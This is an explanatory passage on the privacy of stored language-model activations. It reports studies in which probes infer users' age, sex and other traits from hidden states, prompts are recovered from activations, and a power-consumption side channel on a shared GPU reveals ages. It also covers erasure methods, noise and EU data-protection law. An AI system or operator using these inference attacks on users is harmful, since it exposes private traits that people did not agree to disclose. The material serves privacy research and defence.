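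The information kept in the recurrent state also affected the model's replies. Fu and colleagues took pairs of histories that differed in the VERIFY rule and copied one history's recurrent state into the other, leaving the attention cache unchanged. When the user then gave the VERIFY command, the odds of the copied history's reply relative to the original one increased in all 384 pairs, by about sixfold on average. An operator who wiped the state would therefore change how the assistant behaves.

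Fu and colleagues next tested classifiers on traits that writers hadn't stated, using SynthPAI, a collection of 7,823 online comments by 300 synthetic authors. The classifiers took 8,192 numbers from the recurrent state as input, this time without rounding. For authors not in the training data, their age estimates were off by 6.6 years on average, compared with 11.3 years for always guessing the median age. They also did better on sex, relationship status and education than always guessing the most common answer.

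An observer who could not read the hidden state could still infer some private information from the hardware's power use while running the model.

### Could anyone infer the same from the text?

A hidden state holds no more information than the text it was computed from, and Garg's baselines suggest that, in practice, anyone could often work out the same personal details from the conversation itself.

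The objection holds if whoever has the states also has the text, as a chatbot's provider usually does. It also holds against claims that a model forms a picture of its users. Garg argues that the published accuracies don't settle whether models do this, because the role-played users made their traits so obvious in what they wrote.

A partner that runs a few of the model's layers receives hidden states but not the messages, so it can't apply a word-count classifier to the messages. The privacy risk depends on how much better the partner can guess with the states than without them, so the fair comparison is with always guessing the most common answer or the median age. Fu and colleagues used those baselines.

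Hidden states can disclose information from everything the model read, including text outside the user's latest message. Personal assistants often add stored details about the user to each prompt. If the latest message is a harmless question about pharmacy opening hours, someone with access to the hidden states may learn far more about the user from them than from the message.

A trait may be inferable from a user's text even if the user did not agree to disclose it. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed short comments to 240 people in the United States and asked which of eight traits a language model could infer. Participants recognised the right trait 48 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for random answers. After being told the trait, they tried to rewrite the comment to hide it and succeeded in only 28 percent of cases.

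The more serious doubt about the evidence is its reliance on synthetic data. Wang and colleagues also took their comments from SynthPAI, which they describe as containing traits that language models can reliably infer. In one comment, a taxi driver says that turning 30 made people respect "me driving them around more". Real people don't leave such clues on purpose, so the age estimates from SynthPAI are probably more accurate than those an attacker would get from ordinary users.

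The weak results from real conversations are consistent with this, although the two studies also differ in other ways. For example, SynthPAI has about 26 comments per author, while Neplenbroek and colleagues' probes used one conversation at a time. Neither study tested an assistant that remembers a user for months, which would have much more information about that user.

Synthetic profiles can't show whether a user's writing gives away their age, because that depends on how real people write. They are less of a problem for the other two kinds of disclosure. A user who types "I'm allergic to penicillin" has stated the fact in the prompt, and text recovery works on the tokens regardless of who wrote them.

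## Limiting what stored activations can reveal

Operators can limit what hidden states reveal in several ways, from never saving them to altering the saved vectors. The earlier they act, the less they have to guess about what an attacker will look for.

### Storing nothing, or storing less

A subject probe can run at the end of prefill and return a label such as "law", and the software can then discard the hidden state as usual. Nobody can steal that state later or train a new probe on it. But the operator then can't classify old questions by a new property without keeping the text and rerunning the model. Stored text is no more private than stored activations, but a person can at least read a message, notice that it mentions an allergy and delete that sentence.

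If the operator only wants a record of which subjects people ask about, it can save just the probe's chosen label. One label out of 57 can reveal at most log₂ 57, or about 5.8 bits, about the message. Saving all 57 probabilities can reveal more, because their exact values can vary with a user's age or writing style as well as with the subject. However, the operator can't use saved labels to train a different probe or correct the old one's mistakes.

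If later probes need the vectors themselves, the operator can store only one vector per question. This makes the question's wording much harder to reconstruct but does little to stop someone from predicting a trait. It also rules out probes that need a different layer or token.

### Access and deletion

Encrypting the archive and limiting who can open it protects against thieves and curious staff, but not against misuse by people with permission. It also hinders research, since outsiders can't check results based on vectors they can't see. Homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data that stays encrypted, would in principle hide the vectors even from a partner running part of the model. In *PANOPTICON*, Thornton, Pritom and Gupta (2026) consider it too computationally demanding to use at scale.

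Restricting access to files isn't always enough. In one experiment, Fu and colleagues used an account with no special privileges to infer users' ages from the power consumption of a shared graphics processor that was handling only public requests. The service let this account add requests to the users' sessions, which many services would not allow. After an earlier attack based on power readings, the chip maker NVIDIA recommended turning them off on partitioned processors.

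Deleting vectors on a schedule limits how much one breach exposes. A service that saves 10,000 vectors a day holds 300,000 if it deletes them after 30 days, and 3.65 million if it keeps them for a year. But after the deletion, researchers can no longer study changes over longer periods or rerun an old analysis.

Deleting one user's vectors on request is harder. The operator needs a record linking the vectors to the user's account, and that record also makes the user easier to identify. If the model keeps a recurrent state, the operator also has to rebuild that state from the rest of the conversation.

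### Removing a direction

Concept erasure alters activations so that a classifier can no longer predict a chosen property from them. Residualisation, which Di Cicco used to remove prompt length, requires the property's value for every vector, whereas the erasers described here require labels only during fitting.

Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, with law questions averaging (2, 1) and an equal number of medical questions averaging (−2, −1). Within each subject the two numbers are uncorrelated, and the first varies more, with a variance of 8 against 3. A good linear probe therefore gives the second number more weight, and its direction, scaled to length 1, is w = (0.6, 0.8). Projecting a state h onto the space orthogonal to w gives

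h′ = h − (w · h) w

For the average law state, w · h is 2, so h′ = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). The average medical state becomes (−0.8, 0.6). The old probe now gives both states a score of 0, but a new probe with weights (0.8, −0.6) gives them 1 and −1, so the projection has not removed the information about the subject.

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) addressed this in *Null It Out* with iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

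1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property.
2. Project the vectors onto the classifier's nullspace, the space in which its weights give every vector a score of zero.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors and repeat, until no classifier beats always guessing the most common class.

In the two-number example, the second round removes the direction (0.8, −0.6) and leaves every state at (0, 0), erasing all other information along with the subject. Real hidden states have thousands of dimensions, but many rounds still damage them considerably.

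A better choice of direction avoids most of those rounds. Removing the direction that connects the two averages, here (2, 1), moves both to (0, 0) in one step. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) found that one such projection protected word vectors about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the rest of the space less.

### What LEACE guarantees

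Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, worked out how to make the averages equal while moving the vectors as little as possible. Their formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

where μ is the average vector. W rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance and no two coordinates are correlated. P projects onto the directions that vary with the label, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. In the two-number example this simplifies to

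h′ = h − ((w · h) / 2) × (2, 1)

LEACE thus measures each state along the probe's direction but subtracts along the line between the averages. A law state of (3, −1) has w · h = 1 and becomes (2, −1.5). Both averages move to (0, 0), while individual states still differ. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that LEACE is the same as plain projection if the data already have zero mean, equal variances and no correlations. For a label with k classes, LEACE removes at most k − 1 dimensions, so erasing all 57 MMLU subjects would remove at most 56 of the 4,096 dimensions.

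Belrose and colleagues proved that if every class has the same average vector, no linear predictor b + Wx can achieve a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor, for any loss that is convex in the prediction, such as cross-entropy. They also proved that this guarantee holds only if the class averages are equal.

Even with this guarantee, a linear classifier may still detect the subject. Suppose a coordinate is −1, −1 and 2 for three law questions and 1, 1 and −2 for three medical ones. Both averages are 0, so logistic regression would give every question a probability of 50 percent. But the rule "negative means law" gets four of the six right. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the guarantee also covers only the data used to fit the eraser. On new questions the two averages will differ slightly.

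Erasing one property from activations can only slightly reduce how well a classifier predicts another. When Belrose and colleagues erased gender from a BERT model's vectors for short biographies, a classifier's accuracy at naming the person's profession fell from 79.3 to 77.3 percent.

### What nonlinear classifiers recover

A classifier that can combine coordinates can still separate two subjects whose average activations are equal. If law states are (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and medical states are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), both subjects average (0, 0), but multiplying the two coordinates gives 1 for law and −1 for medicine. Ravfogel and colleagues found the same limitation in word vectors. After 35 rounds of INLP, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words had fallen from 100 to 49.3 percent, but a small neural network still got 85.0 percent right.

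Several newer methods aim to block nonlinear classifiers too. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) presents LEOPARD, which applies LEACE and then learns a further projection that makes the whole distribution of vectors, not just the average, as similar as possible for men and women. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) presents Obliviator, which trains a series of small networks to reduce HSIC, a measure of statistical dependence that also detects nonlinear relationships. In that paper's tests, the best earlier methods left gender or race 8 to 14 percentage points more predictable than chance.

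Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train an encoder e that turns a vector x into an erased version z, and a decoder d that rebuilds x from z and the person's gender c. Training minimises

‖x − d(z, c)‖² + λ HSIC(z, c)

The decoder receives the gender separately, so z can omit it and still keep everything else needed to rebuild x.

The table shows how well classifiers predicted gender and profession from BERT's vectors for biographies. Always guessing the more common gender would be correct about 53.5 percent of the time.

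| Method | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 99.4 | 80.0 | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| LEOPARD, keeping 150 dimensions | 55.9 | 65.5 | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| Obliviator | about 56 | about 56 | Simai and colleagues |
| Obliviator, using profession labels | about 56 | about 61 | Simai and colleagues |
| Encoder and decoder | about 56 | about 74 | Simai and colleagues |

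This is progress, but an accuracy near chance shows only that the classifiers tested failed. Simai and colleagues prove that erasure is complete if the decoder rebuilds x perfectly, z is fully independent of gender, and gender is independent of everything worth keeping. Training may not achieve the first two conditions, and the third can't hold for biographies, because some professions have a far higher proportion of women than others. If z identified every profession correctly, a classifier could use it to predict gender better than chance. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that blocking every nonlinear classifier without damaging the vectors is computationally infeasible unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

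### Related properties and properties nobody listed

The conflict between gender and profession also affects linear erasure. Suppose 80 percent of men's questions are about law and 80 percent of women's are about medicine. Suppose also that a linear score averages a on law questions and b on medical ones, with no difference between men and women within either subject. The score then averages 0.8a + 0.2b on men's questions and 0.2a + 0.8b on women's. Erasing gender linearly requires these averages to be equal, which means a = b, so the score can't separate law from medicine.

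An eraser that equalises men's and women's averages must therefore either lose the linear signal for subject or leave gender detectable within at least one subject. He and colleagues prove this for any two associated yes-or-no labels. In their chest X-ray study, the task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the sensitive fact was whether the patient had a chest tube. After LEACE, classifiers could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

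The paper's alternative to LEACE equalises the averages within each diagnosis. It recovered most of the diagnostic performance lost with LEACE, while keeping leakage within a preset margin of LEACE's. Someone who knows the diagnosis can still guess from it whether there is a tube.

None of these methods protects a property that the operator didn't name. Using LEACE to erase gender from a 4,096-dimensional vector removes one dimension, and the allergy and the user's age may be easy to read from the other 4,095. A better eraser does less damage to the vector, so it also preserves more of the information the operator didn't name. Erasing another property requires labels for it, so an operator who wants to erase health conditions would first have to find out which users have them.

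Fu and colleagues' test, in which the labels were revealed later, shows that this concern applies in practice. When the future use is known, keeping only the 57 subject scores is safer than trying to list everything to remove.

### Erasure as a test of what the model uses

Erasure can also help determine whether a model uses the subject to choose its answer, which probes don't establish. The experimenter erases the subject from the hidden states during the forward pass, runs the remaining layers, and checks whether the answers change.

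*Amnesic Probing* established this design in 2020, applying INLP to BERT's 768-dimensional vectors and measuring the effect on word prediction. Any large change to the vectors might worsen BERT's predictions, so Elazar and colleagues compared each result with the effect of removing the same number of random directions. The table gives percentages for four properties.

| Property | Dimensions removed | Probe accuracy | Words right before | Words right after random removal | Words right after erasure |
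|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 types | 264 | 92.3 | 94.1 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 94.0 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.0 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 7.1 |

Part of speech clearly mattered to the predictions. The start of a phrase was easy to decode, but erasing it did not harm them. The evidence that grammatical relations mattered is much weaker, because removing 738 random directions did almost as much damage as erasing the relations. As a second control, the team gave the erased labels back to the model and retrained its output layer. Accuracy recovered fully for part of speech but only to 73.8 percent for grammatical relations, which means that erasing grammatical relations had also removed other information.

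Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech test with LEACE, which removed 17 dimensions compared with INLP's 360. Erasure had its greatest effect at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE. They also erased part of speech at every layer of larger models. In LLaMA 7B, this raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while random erasure left it at 0.69. A cruder erasure method raised the loss to 3.24, which would have greatly overstated the importance of part of speech.

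Removing a single probe direction isn't enough for this test. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) removed probe directions from small models trained to track quantities such as how deeply brackets are nested. New probes trained on the altered states were as accurate as the original probes in every case tested. In one pretrained model, removing the direction lowered the model's accuracy by only 0.02 percent, but removing every direction INLP found eliminated almost all of it.

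If a model's answers to law questions stay the same after such a removal, the model didn't rely on the erased directions, but it may have used information about the subject from other directions. If the answers change, the cause may be the loss of something else the erased directions carried, such as question length.

The choice of random directions for the control also matters. *Embracing Anisotropy* (2026) masked single coordinates while a model answered questions from all 57 MMLU subjects. Masking lowered accuracy by 4 percent or more for only 12 of the 2,304 coordinates, and by 14.6 percent for the worst one. A subject direction might line up with one of those 12, which a few random directions would rarely do, and the subject direction would then seem important for the wrong reason. Jiang therefore also used random directions along which the states varied about as much as along the probe's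 direction.

### Added noise

Noise doesn't require a list of sensitive properties. Differential privacy turns this idea into a guarantee. If M(x) is the noisy vector saved for message x, then for any two messages x and x′ and any set S of possible results,

P(M(x) in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(x′) in S)

A smaller ε requires more noise. For two equally common groups of messages, the noise limits any classifier's accuracy to e^ε / (1 + e^ε), which is 73 percent at ε = 1 and 95 percent at ε = 3. At ε = 1, the noise would prevent anyone from detecting a penicillin allergy with more than 73 percent accuracy, but it would also impose the same limit on a probe that tells law from medicine. Developers more often add the noise while training a model, which protects the people in the training data but not vectors saved later.

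Less noise gives a weaker guarantee but may still hinder an attacker. In Fu and colleagues' test on the Granite model, noise cut accuracy to about 40 percent on the private condition but only to about 70 percent on the reply rule. An operator can't assume that noise will always affect the useful property less than the private one.

### Personal data and new purposes in EU law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". Under Recital 26, a person is identifiable if someone could identify them by means reasonably likely to be used. Although the GDPR doesn't mention activations, a hidden state stored under a user's account almost certainly meets this definition. Replacing the account name with a code doesn't change this for a provider that can reverse the code.

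Vectors that are personal data for the company that sends them may not be for someone who receives only the vectors. In September 2025, in EDPS v SRB, the EU's Court of Justice held that coded data can be personal for the sender but not for a recipient with no reasonable means of identifying anyone. The case concerned written comments passed to a consultancy, not vectors. For a partner running part of a model, the outcome would probably depend on whether it could use the vectors to reconstruct messages that contain names.

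The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, came closest to addressing the technical question in its Opinion 28/2024. The Board considers a trained model anonymous only if the likelihood of obtaining training data about individuals from it is insignificant. The opinion doesn't cover hidden states computed from a user's prompt. The same standard would be hard to meet for a full set of hidden states, since attackers have recovered whole prompts from them.

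Reusing activations also raises the issue of purpose limitation. Article 5 requires organisations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and forbids later uses incompatible with those purposes. It also requires them to keep no more data than they need, and for no longer than they need it, which is a reason to store less and delete on schedule.

Unless the user consents or a specific law allows the new use, Article 6(4) of the GDPR requires the operator to consider how closely the new purpose is linked to the original one, the context of collection, how sensitive the data are, the consequences for the user, and safeguards such as encryption. Using a subject label to choose which model answers a question is close to the original purpose, but training a probe to find pregnant users for advertisers is not. The GDPR treats scientific research and statistics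 as compatible purposes if the organisation has suitable safeguards.

Article 9 of the GDPR sets stricter rules for data about health, religion, sexual orientation and other sensitive matters. In 2022, in case C-184/20, the Court of Justice held that these rules also cover data that reveal such matters indirectly. The rules would probably cover a probe's prediction that a user has cancer. The court didn't have to consider whether stored activations are already health data before anyone has trained such a probe.
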